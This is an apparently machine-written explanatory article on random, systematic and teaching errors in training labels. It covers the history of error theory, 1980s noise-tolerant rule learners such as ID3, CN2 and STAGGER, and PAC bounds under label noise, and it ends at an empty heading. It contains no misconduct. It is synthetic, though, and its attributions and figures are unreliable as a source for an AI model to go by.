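# Random, systematic and teaching errors in training data, and how learners cope with them

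## Three kinds of error in data

Machine learning programs form rules from examples, which come from measurements, records and human judgments. Some of these examples are wrong, and how much harm they do depends largely on what caused the errors. Typing errors that are equally likely in any record tend to cancel out when there are many records. A faulty instrument or an expert with a mistaken belief makes the same error repeatedly, so further records from that source will contain it too. In a 1990 chapter, the computer scientists Pavel Brazdil and Peter Clark divided the errors in such data into random errors, systematic errors and teaching errors. Astronomers and surveyors had already distinguished random from systematic error in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they had to decide what to do with observations that disagreed.

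### Learning to recognise diseased plants

Suppose a grower wants a program that can tell diseased plants from healthy ones. An assistant measures the leaf length, leaf yellowness and soil moisture of 1,000 plants. A plant pathologist then looks at each plant and writes down "diseased" or "healthy". Each plant is an example, its measurements are its features, and the pathologist's answer is its label. The 1,000 plants and their labels form the training set. The learner is the program that forms a rule from the training set, and the target rule is the one it ought to find, which would sort every plant by its true condition. The pathologist is the teacher, meaning whoever or whatever supplies labels, examples, demonstrations or rewards, so another program can also be a teacher. The grower keeps another 500 labelled plants out of the training as a test set and counts how often the learner's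 answers for them agree with the labels.

A random error occurs independently of the example's content. For instance, the assistant sometimes hits the wrong key when entering a label, equally often for every sort of plant. A systematic error depends on the example or on the way of measuring, and so recurs in the same direction. The yellowness meter, for example, stands near a window and reads too high for every plant the assistant measures in the afternoon. A teaching error comes from the teacher's beliefs, judgment or choice of examples. Here, the pathologist believes that yellow leaves always mean disease, and so marks as diseased some healthy plants that only lack water.

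Keyboard slips and the mistaken belief can make labels wrong equally often but affect a learner differently. If the slips spoil one label in ten, the noise rate η, the probability that a label is wrong, is 0.1. Among 25 plants with nearly the same measurements and the same true condition, two or three will typically carry the wrong label, and a learner that goes by the majority will get such a group wrong less than once in a million times. If instead the assistant types perfectly, but the pathologist mislabels the healthy but thirsty plants, which make up a tenth of the crop, the noise rate is again 0.1. But among 25 of these thirsty plants, all 25 labels are wrong, so the majority is wrong too.

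The test set can mislead too, because its labels come from the same source as the training labels. With keyboard slips, a learner that has found the target rule is right about every plant but agrees with only about 90% of the test labels. A learner that has copied the pathologist's belief agrees with all the test labels based on that belief but is wrong about one plant in ten, so a grower who compared the two scores would choose the worse program.

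Random slips also do some damage if the learner follows the training set too closely. A rule detailed enough to reproduce every label will reproduce the slips too. It may classify plants with leaves between 71 and 72 millimetres long as healthy because someone pressed the wrong key when labelling one such plant. Overfitting means fitting accidents and errors in the training data in a way that reduces accuracy on new data. Designers of rule learners in the 1980s used pruning to limit it, cutting away the parts of a rule that too few examples support. Pruning would not remove the pathologist's mistake, since about a hundred examples support it.

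### What averaging can and cannot remove

Astronomers met the same problem when several observations of one star disagreed. Sheynin (2017) recounts in *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* that Thomas Simpson set out in 1756 to refute unnamed authors who held that one good observation was as plausible as the mean of many. Simpson gave the possible errors definite chances, symmetric about zero, and calculated how likely the mean was to miss by more than a certain amount. This was the first use of probability in the treatment of measurements. He concluded that the mean was always preferable to a single observation, but his calculation supported this only for the error distributions he had assumed.

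Symmetry about zero leaves out systematic errors, which all point one way. Ancient astronomers undoubtedly knew of these, in Sheynin's judgment, but Daniel Bernoulli gets the credit for first explicitly separating them from random errors, in a 1780 memoir on pendulum clocks. A pendulum that beats seconds makes 86,400 swings in a day. Bernoulli supposed that each swing was too slow or too fast by the same tiny amount, with equal chances, and found that on half of all days the number of slow swings would be within about 100 of 43,200. On those days the slow and fast swings nearly cancel, and the clock is off by no more than the error of about 200 swings. If every swing were too slow by that amount, the clock would be off by the error of all 86,400. Random errors of this sort add up in proportion to the square root of the time, while systematic errors add up in proportion to the time. The square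 root depends on the swings being independent, and Bernoulli did not consider whether one swing might influence the next.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the mean of repeated measurements. Let the true value be μ, and let each reading be μ + b + eᵢ. Here b is the bias, which is the same every time, and eᵢ is the random part, which has an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of σ, and is independent from one reading to the next. The mean of n readings then misses the true value by b + ē, where ē is the mean of the n random parts. The square of this error is

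b² + 2bē + ē².

The middle term has an expected value of zero, because ē does. For the last term, write out the square of the sum e₁ + … + eₙ. It contains n squares, each with expected value σ², and a great many products of two different random parts, each with expected value zero because the parts are independent. The sum squared therefore has expected value nσ², and dividing by n² to get from the sum to the mean leaves σ²/n. So

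expected squared error = b² + σ²/n.

Take a scale that reads 2 g too high, with a random spread of 10 g.

| Readings | Bias | Random part (σ/√n) | Expected squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 g | 10 g | 104 g² | 10.2 g |
| 25 | 2 g | 2 g | 8 g² | 2.8 g |
| 2,500 | 2 g | 0.2 g | 4.04 g² | 2.0 g |

The first 24 repetitions are worthwhile, but the next 2,475 only reduce the typical error from 2.8 g to 2.0 g, and no number of further repetitions will bring it below 2 g. The readings also don't reveal the bias, because a 500 g object on this scale produces the same readings as a 502 g object on a scale without bias. The bias is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of this kind would determine it, and someone has to put a known weight on the scale to measure it.

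The formula applies only loosely to learners, since labels like "diseased" and "healthy" have no mean. But a learner pools the labels of similar examples, which likewise reduces whatever varies independently from label to label and keeps whatever the labels share.

### Gauss's irregular and constant errors

Carl Friedrich Gauss gave the classical statement of this distinction in a memoir on combining observations, presented at Göttingen in February 1821. Millet quotes the passage in *La méthode des moindres carrés*, using the French translation of 1855. Gauss says irregular errors depend on circumstances that vary from one observation to the next and have no connection with the result. His examples are the imperfection of the senses and the trembling of the air that blurs the view through a telescope. Constant or regular errors are the same in all observations of the same kind, or depend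 on circumstances essentially connected with the result. The latter possibility matters for learning because it includes errors that vary with the thing observed. The pathologist's labels have this kind of error, since they are right for green plants but wrong for thirsty yellow ones.

Gauss also saw that the distinction between the two kinds is partly relative. A surveyor reads angles off a circle engraved with divisions, some of which are slightly misplaced. If the surveyor measures one angle repeatedly at the same place on the circle, a misplaced division adds a constant error. If the surveyor measures many different angles, the readings fall on different parts of the circle, and the errors behave like irregular ones. Once someone tabulates the error at each division, they no longer do, because the surveyor can correct for them.

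A systematic error can become a random one if the observer varies the conditions. Suppose a laboratory has 2,500 scales, whose biases scatter around zero with a spread of 2 g, and takes one reading on each. The biases now add to the random spread of 10 g in each reading, and the expected squared error of the average is (2² + 10²)/2,500, or about 0.04 g². The typical error is 0.2 g, compared with 2 g when all the readings came from a single scale. Sheynin's collection of sayings, *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021), includes the maxim that repeating an observation under precisely the same circumstances is "a mere waste of time". A comment in the same collection suggests that systematic errors in one set of measurements shifted somewhat at different pressures, and so became partly random. Varying the scales helps only if their biases scatter around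 zero. If the factory had set every scale 2 g too high, the average would still be about 2 g too high.

After distinguishing constant errors from irregular ones, Gauss set the constant errors aside. In the passage that Millet quotes, he left it to the observer to look for their causes and remove them, or at least to estimate their effect and correct each observation. His theory would deal with the irregular errors, which nobody can calculate individually but which a skilful combination of results can reduce. According to Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, Gauss promised to return to the case in which some systematic error remains, but never did.

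In the field, Gauss measured each angle as many times as seemed necessary. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* comments that he did not quite believe the formulas for precision, apparently because of systematic errors. He knew the main systematic errors in surveying well, and *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) credits him with detecting those caused by the sideways bending of light in air and by the engraving of the circles. Sheynin reports that later surveyors applied Gauss's formula for precision only after finishing a whole chain of triangles, when they could check whether the angles of each triangle added up to the right total and whether the chain agreed with separately measured baselines at its two ends. These checks use information that repeating the same reading does not provide. For the grower,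 the counterpart would be a laboratory test for the disease on a few dozen plants, especially the yellow ones.

Another limit of averaging is that a mean preserves a constant fault in the instrument as well as a constant fact about the world. In 1844 the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet sorted the causes that make numbers vary into constant causes, variable causes such as the seasons, and accidental causes. As Millet quotes him, the purpose of averages was chiefly to eliminate the accidental causes and so learn about the others. Quetelet thought the constant causes were the ones worth finding, but averaging does not separate them from constant faults in the instrument. The same problem arises for a learner that extracts the stable pattern from its labels.

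### Brazdil and Clark's division

Brazdil and Clark's chapter, "Learning from Imperfect Data", came out of a February 1988 workshop in Sesimbra, Portugal, whose papers Brazdil and Konolige (1990) edited as *Machine Learning, Meta-Reasoning and Logics*. It concerns systems that interact with the real world and so must deal with errors in their observations. In the abstract, Brazdil and Clark distinguish "random errors, systematic errors or errors in teaching", and introduce the three with "such as", which leaves room for others. They promise to examine techniques then in use in artificial intelligence for random errors, but only to discuss how one could deal with the others. Gauss left a similar imbalance. The lack of a term does not explain the chapter's imbalance, since Schlimmer and Granger (1986) had already listed "systematic noise" among the key words of *Incremental Learning from Noisy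 Data*.

Many of the chapter's references concern rule learners in noisy domains, but two bear on what to do when errors have a structure. One is Richard Burton's work on diagnosing "bugs", the faulty procedures behind pupils' wrong answers in arithmetic. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 35 to 52 − 27 and will make the same kind of mistake wherever borrowing is necessary, so anyone who has worked out the procedure can predict the next wrong answer. The other is Werner Emde's paper on non-cumulative learning, in which a learner has to give up earlier conclusions as well as add new ones.

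The three categories overlap because "random" and "systematic" describe the pattern of an error, while "teaching" names its source. A teacher's errors can have either pattern. In Angluin and Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples*, the teacher makes independent random errors in classifying the examples, whereas the pathologist's belief about yellow leaves leads to systematic ones. Other sources can also produce both patterns. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, name insufficient information, expert mistakes and encoding errors as origins of wrong labels. An encoding error may be random, such as a stray keystroke, or systematic, such as two codes that one clinic has swapped on a form for years. Statisticians have since described the patterns in more detail, separating class-conditional noise, whose rate depends only on the true class, from example-dependent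 noise, whose rate varies with the features.

The case for treating teaching errors as a separate category is that a teacher, unlike a scale, has beliefs and purposes that a learner can work with. If pattern decides what averaging can do, each teaching error could be classed as random or systematic, but a learner can also question the pathologist. Showing the pathologist the same plant again a week later will usually expose a careless slip. It will not expose a mistaken belief, which produces the same answer both times, but asking for the reason might.

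A learner can also model the teacher, much as Burton modelled pupils. If it works out that the pathologist calls every yellow plant diseased, it can ignore the labels on yellow plants, which add nothing to what the meter already shows, and keep trusting the labels on green plants. It still needs other evidence to find out which yellow plants are diseased.

The argument is weaker when the teacher is a program. A program that checks a learner's answers can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative), and it has no reasons for doing either. But its designer had reasons, and the errors often follow from the designer's assumptions.

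A teacher's reason for choosing examples can mislead a learner even when every label is correct. Suppose a plant pathologist picks twenty severe cases for the training set because they show the disease most clearly, as one might when teaching students. A learner that treats these cases as a representative sample of diseased plants will classify a plant with a few faint spots as healthy. A student who understood why the pathologist chose severe cases would take a second look at the spots.

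## Random noise in the rule learners of the 1980s

Most of the techniques for random errors that Brazdil and Clark set out to examine corrected a single assumption made by many early learners, which searched only for rules with no counterexamples in the training set. Clark and Niblett (1987), in *Induction in Noisy Domains*, call this the "noiseless domain" assumption. It holds that the examples contain no errors and that the features describe them completely, so that two examples with the same description always belong to the same class. Real data usually violate both conditions.

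### One wrong label in ten

A decision tree is a rule made of successive tests. Each internal node tests one feature, and each leaf gives a class. ID3, a program that J. Ross Quinlan developed to classify chess endgames, builds the tree from the top down. It picks the feature that best separates the classes, divides the examples by that feature, and repeats this in each group until every group contains only one class.

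Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, measures the separation by entropy. For a group with p diseased and n healthy plants, this is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)),

which is 0 if all the plants belong to one class and 1 if the classes are equally common. The gain from a test is the entropy of the group minus the average entropy of its subgroups, weighted by their size.

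Suppose that spotted plants are always diseased and all others are healthy, but the assistant has entered the wrong label for plant 5.

| Plant | Spots | Soil | Leaves | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | moist | long | diseased |
| 2 | yes | moist | long | diseased |
| 3 | yes | moist | short | diseased |
| 4 | yes | dry | short | diseased |
| 5 | yes | dry | long | healthy (wrong) |
| 6 | no | dry | long | healthy |
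| 7 | no | dry | short | healthy |
| 8 | no | dry | short | healthy |
| 9 | no | moist | long | healthy |
| 10 | no | moist | short | healthy |

The ten labels have an entropy of 0.971. Testing for spots gains 0.610, testing the soil gains 0.125 and testing leaf length gains nothing, so ID3 starts with spots. The branch for plants without spots ends there, since all five are healthy. With correct labels the other branch would end too, and the tree would have three nodes. But the spotted group contains four "diseased" labels and one "healthy" one, so ID3 continues. Testing the soil now gains 0.322 and testing leaf length gains 0.171, so ID3 tests the soil next. This leaves plants 4 and 5 together on the dry branch, and leaf length then separates them. The final tree has seven nodes and fits all ten labels, but it will classify every future spotted plant with long leaves in dry soil as healthy.

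Quinlan gives a similar example with 14 Saturday mornings described by their weather. One wrong label increases the smallest tree that fits the data from 8 nodes to 12. An error in a feature can even make a perfect fit impossible. If the assistant had also recorded short leaves for plant 5, plants 4 and 5 would have the same description but different labels.

### Stopping, majority leaves and pruning

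To avoid the extra branch, the learner has to detect that the soil test is useless, and the gain alone doesn't show this. Even a feature with random values nearly always has some gain, because it rarely splits every class in exactly the same proportions. Quinlan tried requiring a minimum gain, but a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant features excluded relevant ones too.

A chi-square test worked better. It compares the number of examples of each class in each branch with the number expected if the feature had nothing to do with the class, and adds up (observed − expected)²/expected. In the split on spots, each branch would be expected to hold two diseased and three healthy plants. The actual numbers are 4 and 1 in one branch, 0 and 5 in the other, and the sum is 6.67. With two branches and two classes, 99% confidence requires 6.63, so the test for spots just passes. The soil test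 among the five spotted plants scores only 1.88, and the tree stops growing there. (The chi-square approximation is poor for such small numbers, but the steps are the same for large ones.)

The learner must now give one answer for a group with mixed labels. It could store the proportion diseased, 0.8, or answer with the majority label, "diseased". For these five plants, the proportion gives a smaller sum of squared errors (0.8 against 1), but the majority label gives a smaller sum of absolute errors (1 against 1.6). Quinlan expected leaves that used the majority label to make fewer mistakes, and they did.

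Stopping early can fail when two features matter only in combination. If a disease strikes long-leaved plants in dry soil and short-leaved plants in moist soil, neither feature may show any gain alone, so the tree will stop growing before it reaches the second test. Pruning avoids this by growing the full tree first and then cutting it back.

Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) describe one common version, reduced-error pruning. The learner keeps some labelled examples out of the training set. For each internal node, it tries replacing everything from that node down with a leaf for the most common class there, and checks the result on the held-out examples. It makes the replacement that improves accuracy most, then repeats this until any further replacement would lower accuracy. Suppose the held-out set includes two spotted plants with long leaves in dry soil, both correctly labelled. The seven-node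 tree gets both wrong, and replacing its soil test with the leaf "diseased" corrects them. Replacing the test for spots as well would make the tree label every plant "healthy", which is wrong for every spotted one, so pruning stops. The method needs separate examples for training, pruning and testing, so it suits large datasets.

Pruning also made trees easier to read. Quinlan wrote in *Simplifying Decision Trees* that many systems of the time produced accurate trees that were too complex for experts to understand.

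### How CN2 searches for rules

Ryszard Michalski's AQ algorithm produced if-then rules through a search that was harder to adapt to noise. The search starts from one example of a class, the seed, and adds tests to a condition until the condition covers the seed but no example of any other class. A single mislabelled example can therefore cause it to add tests. AQ systems usually handled noise before or after the search. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, changed the search itself.

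CN2 begins with an empty condition, which covers every example. It extends this condition by one test in every possible way, scores the results, keeps the best few (15 in the experiments) and extends those in turn. As it searches, it records the best condition so far that has passed a significance test. When the search ends, CN2 turns that condition into a rule predicting the most common class among the examples it covers, removes those examples and starts again on the rest. Once no condition passes the significance test, it adds a default rule that predicts the most common class in the training set. CN2 classifies a new example using the first rule in the list that fits.

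The score is again entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the covered examples that belong to class i. Suppose that, for each of two conditions, 70% of the covered examples belong to one class. If the other 30% all belong to a second class, the entropy is 0.88. If they are split evenly among three other classes, it is 1.36. CN2 chooses the condition with the lower entropy, since one more test might remove one unwanted class more easily than three.

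The significance test uses the likelihood ratio

2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ/eᵢ),

where fᵢ is the number of covered examples in class i, and eᵢ is the number expected if the condition had picked equally many examples at random. With two equally common classes, a condition that covers a single example scores 2 ln 2, or 1.39, and fails. One that covers five examples of the same class scores 6.93 and just passes at 99%.

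This combination still favoured small rules. In *Rule Induction with CN2*, Clark and Boswell compare the five-example rule with one that covers 1,000 examples of one class and one of the other. The large rule is far more trustworthy, but CN2 chooses the small one because its entropy is zero. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because CN2 then favours the smallest rule that passes it. Clark and Boswell replaced entropy with an estimate of accuracy on new data, (n_c + 1)/(n + k), where n is the number of examples covered, n_c the number in the predicted class and k the number of classes. This estimate is 99.8% for the large rule and 85.7% for the small one. Across twelve tasks, with the significance test switched off, using it instead of entropy raised average accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

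### Three medical tasks

Clark and Niblett compared CN2 with ASSISTANT, a tree learner descended from ID3 that uses pruning, and AQR, their own plain version of AQ. They used patient records from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. The tasks were to diagnose 148 lymphography patients, to predict whether breast cancer would return within five years in 286 patients, and to locate the primary tumour in 339 patients, with 22 possible sites. Each program trained on 70% of the records and was tested on the other 30%, and the results are averages over five random splits. The numbers in brackets give the size of the trees in nodes and of the rules in tests.

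| Program | Lymphography | Breast cancer | Primary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 56% (1) | 71% (1) | 26% (1) |
| ASSISTANT, unpruned | 79% (41) | 62% (112) | 40% (178) |
| ASSISTANT, pruned | 78% (36) | 68% (44) | 42% (52) |
| AQR | 76% (76) | 72% (208) | 35% (562) |
| CN2, 99% threshold | 82% (12) | 71% (4) | 36% (19) |

The differences in size are much larger than those in accuracy. On breast cancer, AQR used 208 tests to reach 72% accuracy, while CN2 used four to reach 71%, a difference in accuracy of about one patient in the test set of 86. AQR classified every breast cancer training record correctly, but only 72% of new patients. Clark and Niblett call the comparison unfair to AQ, because people rarely used it without additional methods for handling noise. They cite experiments in which AQ15, a version with pruning, did about as well as CN2 and ASSISTANT.

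The unpruned tree was less accurate on the breast cancer data than always predicting the more common class. Clark and Boswell explain how this can happen. Suppose 70% of cases belong to one of two classes and the features carry no information about the class. A tree with one training example per leaf then predicts each class as often as it occurs, so it is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 for always predicting the more common class.

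These tasks are a limited test of how learners cope with wrong records, because staff had checked the breast cancer and tumour data after collecting them. The tasks were probably difficult mainly because the features left out much of what determines the outcome. Clark and Niblett therefore also created artificial tasks and randomised a known share of the values, including labels. In the first task, with two values per feature, pruning raised ASSISTANT's accuracy from 86% to 91% at 10% noise, and from 65% to 76% at 40%. In a second task, with eight values per feature, ASSISTANT's pruning removed nothing.

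### Noise in features and noise in labels

Quinlan had measured the effects of the two kinds of noise separately. He used 551 chess positions, each described by 39 two-valued features. A noise level of 5% meant that each value subject to noise had a 5% chance of being replaced by one chosen at random from the possible values. Quinlan trained a tree on the noisy positions, then added fresh noise to the same positions and counted the tree's mistakes on them, averaging over twenty repetitions.

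| Noise level | Most sensitive feature | All features | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 27.8% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| 70% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 25.9% | 49.6% |

At every noise level, label noise did more harm than noise in any single feature. But noise in all the features at once did more harm than label noise until the level reached 70%. At the same level, noise in all the features introduces far more errors. A random replacement leaves a two-valued entry unchanged half the time, so a level of 5% makes about 14 of the 551 labels wrong. The same level in all 39 features produces an average of about one wrong value per position, and about 63% of positions contain at least one. Feature noise also affects the tree both in training and in use, whereas label noise affects only training.

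The error from noise in all features peaks at 40% and then declines. At medium levels, the tree still splits on features that pass the chi-square test, but its answers are close to random guesses made in proportion to the class frequencies. If the classes are split 70/30, such guesses are wrong 42% of the time. At higher levels, every feature fails the test and the tree shrinks to a single majority leaf, which would be wrong only 30% of the time.

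Quinlan also tested whether clean training data help when later measurements are noisy. At the higher noise levels, a correct tree built from clean data did worse on noisy positions than an imperfect tree built from data with similar noise. The clean tree depends on tests that noise has made unreliable, while training on noisy data limits the tree to features that remain informative. Quinlan concluded that cleaning the features is counterproductive if the same features will be very noisy in use.

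This argument does not apply to labels, because the tree never receives a label when it classifies a new case. A grower who will use a cheap moisture meter in the field should therefore train the tree on readings from that meter and spend any budget for corrections on checking the labels. If the grower will soon have a better meter, cleaner readings are also worth having.

### Stored examples with a good record

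A nearest-neighbour learner stores examples instead of forming rules, and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored example. To save memory, a version called Growth stores only the training examples that it misclassifies when it first sees them. This works badly with noise, because a mislabelled example usually has a different label from its neighbours, so Growth misclassifies it and stores it.

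Aha and Kibler, in *Noise-Tolerant Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, added a trial period for stored examples. Their program, NTGrowth, counts how often each stored example would have classified later training examples correctly. An example with a common label will often be right by luck, so the program compares the example's accuracy with the frequency of its class. Aha and Kibler deliberately made acceptance harder than deletion. The program starts using an example only when its accuracy is above that frequency at 90% confidence, but deletes it when its accuracy is below that frequency at 75% confidence.

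Aha and Kibler tested both programs on 250 artificial examples with 10% of the labels wrong. Over 50 trials, 28.3% of the examples that Growth stored had wrong labels, compared with 0.5% of those that NTGrowth accepted. NTGrowth was also more accurate than Growth on all six other databases, although it gained less on congressional voting records, which contained little noise. But Aha and Kibler warn that the method cannot distinguish noise from exceptions. A correctly labelled plant with an unusual form of the disease also disagrees with its neighbours, so NTGrowth may delete it.

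### Noise or a changing rule

A surprising example can also mean that the target rule has changed. If spotted plants start turning out healthy, the assistant may be making slips, or a harmless fungus may have arrived that causes the same spots. Schlimmer and Granger designed STAGGER to handle both possibilities while receiving examples one at a time.

STAGGER gives each feature two weights, LS and LN. LS is the probability of the feature among positive examples divided by its probability among negative ones. LN is the same ratio for the feature's absence. To classify a new example, the program starts with the general odds of a positive case, multiplies them by LS for every feature present and by LN for every feature absent, and predicts "positive" if the result exceeds 1. It may also combine features after a mistake, trying a narrower condition joined by "and" after a false positive and a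 broader one joined by "or" after a false negative.

With two weights, the direction of the errors matters. Take 100 diseased plants, all spotted, and 100 healthy plants without spots. Suppose 50 labels are wrong. If the errors fall equally on both groups, LS for spots is 3 and LN is 1/3. If all 50 are diseased plants labelled healthy, LS is still 3 but LN is 0, because no plant without spots is labelled diseased. Schlimmer and Granger call such one-way errors systematic. In their tests, STAGGER still formed an accurate description when all the positive examples had random labels, but its performance fell severely when the negative examples did too.

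STAGGER detects a change by monitoring the combined conditions it has adopted. One odd example barely changes a weight based on many cases, but a long run of them pushes a condition below the standard it met when it was adopted. STAGGER then restores the simpler conditions that the combined one had replaced. Schlimmer and Granger changed the target rule twice during training, from "small and red" to "green or circular" and then to "medium or large". Accuracy fell after each change and then recovered. Recovery took considerably longer when STAGGER had trained on more than four times as many examples of each rule, because the evidence that protects a learner from noise also makes it slower to adapt to a real change.

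### Scattered errors and well-supported rules

All these methods evaluate a pattern by how many examples support it, so they depend on errors being scattered and on true regularities having more support than accidental ones. Quinlan limits the word "noise" to non-systematic errors. The pathologist's errors about yellow leaves are systematic, so pruning against the same pathologist's labels would keep them. Pruning may also remove a rare but real form of the disease, since three cases in 1,000 plants may have no more support than three typing errors.

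A learner that searches many rules can also find some that fit the training data well only by chance. When Clark and Niblett randomised every value in their first artificial task, there was nothing to learn, but CN2 still produced rules with 28 tests in total. They counted 1,320 possible rules with three tests, each covering about 12 of the 100 training examples. At 99% confidence, about 13 of these would pass by chance. The number of examples a learner needs to rule out such rules depends on the noise rate and the number of rules it considers, and sample-size guarantees give the exact relation.

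## How much error a learner can tolerate in theory

A hundred examples were too few to stop CN2 from finding rules in pure noise. Researchers use computational learning theory to calculate how many would be enough, given assumptions about where the examples and the errors come from. The theory's standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

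Two parameters set the standard a PAC learner must meet. The accuracy parameter ε is the largest share of future examples that its rule may get wrong. The confidence parameter δ is the highest allowed probability that the rule exceeds this share because the training examples happened to be unrepresentative. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird illustrate both in *Learning from Noisy Examples* with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. If the official must classify 80% of travellers correctly, ε is 0.2. If the authorities want to be 98% sure that one training period will achieve this, δ is 0.02. Future travellers must come from the same distribution as those in the training period, but the guarantee has to hold whatever that distribution is.

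When the labels are correct, a learner can pick any rule that fits all m training examples. Suppose it has N candidate rules, one of which is the target rule. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of examples fits a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than N such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below N·e^(−εm). This bound equals δ when m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ). For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 100 examples are enough.

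One wrong label breaks the method, because the target rule no longer fits every example, and perhaps no candidate does.

### Labels that flip at random

In Angluin and Laird's model, only the labels can be wrong. Each label is flipped to its opposite with probability η, independently of the features and of the other flips. The noise rate η must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information about the target rule, and above one half they fit the opposite rule better.

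The learner now looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels. Let d be a rule's distance from the target rule, meaning the probability that the two classify a random example differently. The rule disagrees with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, which has probability d(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. Its disagreement rate is therefore

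d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The target rule has d = 0 and disagrees with the labels at rate η. Every other rule disagrees more often, by d(1 − 2η), so with enough examples the rule with the fewest disagreements will be the target rule or one close to it. If η is 0.2, the target rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of the plants disagrees with 26%. With clean labels the gap would be ten percentage points instead of six.

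To find out how many examples are enough, compare the gap with the luck of the draw. Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, writes the argument out in full. Call a rule bad if its distance is more than ε. The gap between the target rule and any bad rule is at least g = ε(1 − 2η). A bad rule can win only if the target rule's observed disagreement rate is at least g/2 too high, or if some bad rule's is at least g/2 too low. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a deviation in m independent trials to e^(−2m(g/2)²), or e^(−mg²/2). It is enough to make this at most δ/(2N), since even N such chances then add up to less than δ. Solving for m gives

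m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers.

| Noise rate η | Target rule disagrees | Rule with d = 0.1 disagrees | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | about 2,100 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 26% | about 5,900 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | about 53,000 |

These are loose upper bounds. Without noise, the earlier argument needed only about 100 examples because it relied on the target rule never disagreeing with them. Laird later improved the noisy bound so that it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

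The number of candidate rules, N, matters much less than the noise because the number of examples needed depends on N only through ln N. At η = 0.2, a million rules need about 9,700 examples, compared with 5,900 for a thousand. Raising η from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the number of examples needed by nine. If there are infinitely many candidates, as when a rule can use any leaf length as its cutoff, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension takes the place of ln N. This dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Laird showed that a learner can identify a class of rules from finitely many noisy examples exactly when this dimension is finite, which is also the condition without noise.

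### Estimating the noise rate

The formula for m requires an upper bound on η that is below one half. Angluin and Laird show that the learner can get this bound from the noisy data. The target rule is expected to disagree with a fraction η of the noisy labels, and no rule is expected to disagree with fewer, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules estimates η.

How precise the estimate has to be depends on how close η is to one half, which the learner doesn't know in advance. Their procedure therefore works in rounds. It first guesses that η is below 1/4, draws some examples and finds the lowest disagreement rate. It accepts the guess if this rate is below 1/8, a threshold set lower than 1/4 to allow for chance. Otherwise it raises the guess to 3/8, draws a larger sample and requires a rate below 5/16. Each further round halves the gap between the guess and one half. If the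 true rate is 0.2 and the lowest observed rate is close to that, the procedure rejects the first guess and stops at 3/8. The extra rounds increase the total number of examples only slightly.

The estimate depends on the target rule being among the candidates. If it is missing, the lowest disagreement rate will include the best available rule's own errors, and the estimate will be too high. Systematic errors can make the estimate too low. If the rule followed by the pathologist who calls every yellow plant diseased is also a candidate, it will fit all the labels. The learner will then estimate a noise rate of zero, even though a tenth of the labels are wrong.

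### The cost of finding the best rule

Enough examples are of little use if the search takes too long. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be NP-hard, even for rules that simply list the features an example must have. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of them.)

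Their proof turns a known hard problem into a training set. The problem is to find the fewest junctions at which to post guards in a museum, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Each of the museum's n junctions becomes a feature, and requiring that feature represents posting a guard there. For each junction, the training set has one positive example that lacks only that junction's feature. A rule that requires the feature gets this example wrong, so each guard adds one disagreement. For each corridor, the set has n + 1 copies of a negative example that lacks only the features of the junctions at its two ends. A rule gets these copies right only if it requires at least one of those two features. Leaving a corridor unguarded therefore adds n + 1 disagreements, more than posting guards at every junction, so the best rule gives the smallest set of guards that covers every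 corridor.

This result rules out only one strategy. For the same kind of rule, Angluin and Laird found a fast method that tests each condition separately. Suppose a plant is healthy if it meets certain conditions on 20 yes-or-no features. A rule may require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, which gives 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion, but only 40 single conditions. To test the condition "no spots", the learner looks at the spotted plants. If the condition belongs to the target rule, all spotted plants are diseased, and a share η of them will be labelled healthy by mistake. To test the condition "long leaves", it looks at the short-leaved plants. If leaf length is irrelevant and half of these plants are healthy, about half will be labelled healthy at any noise rate. The learner keeps a condition if the share of healthy labels among the plants that fail it is close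 to η, and drops the condition if that share is clearly higher. If almost every plant meets a condition, keeping or dropping it makes little difference.

The resulting rule only has to be within ε of the target rule with probability 1 − δ. This is easier than minimizing disagreements with the training set, which the rule may not do. The full method also handles conditions of the form "A or B or C", as long as each has at most a fixed number of alternatives.

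### Statistical queries

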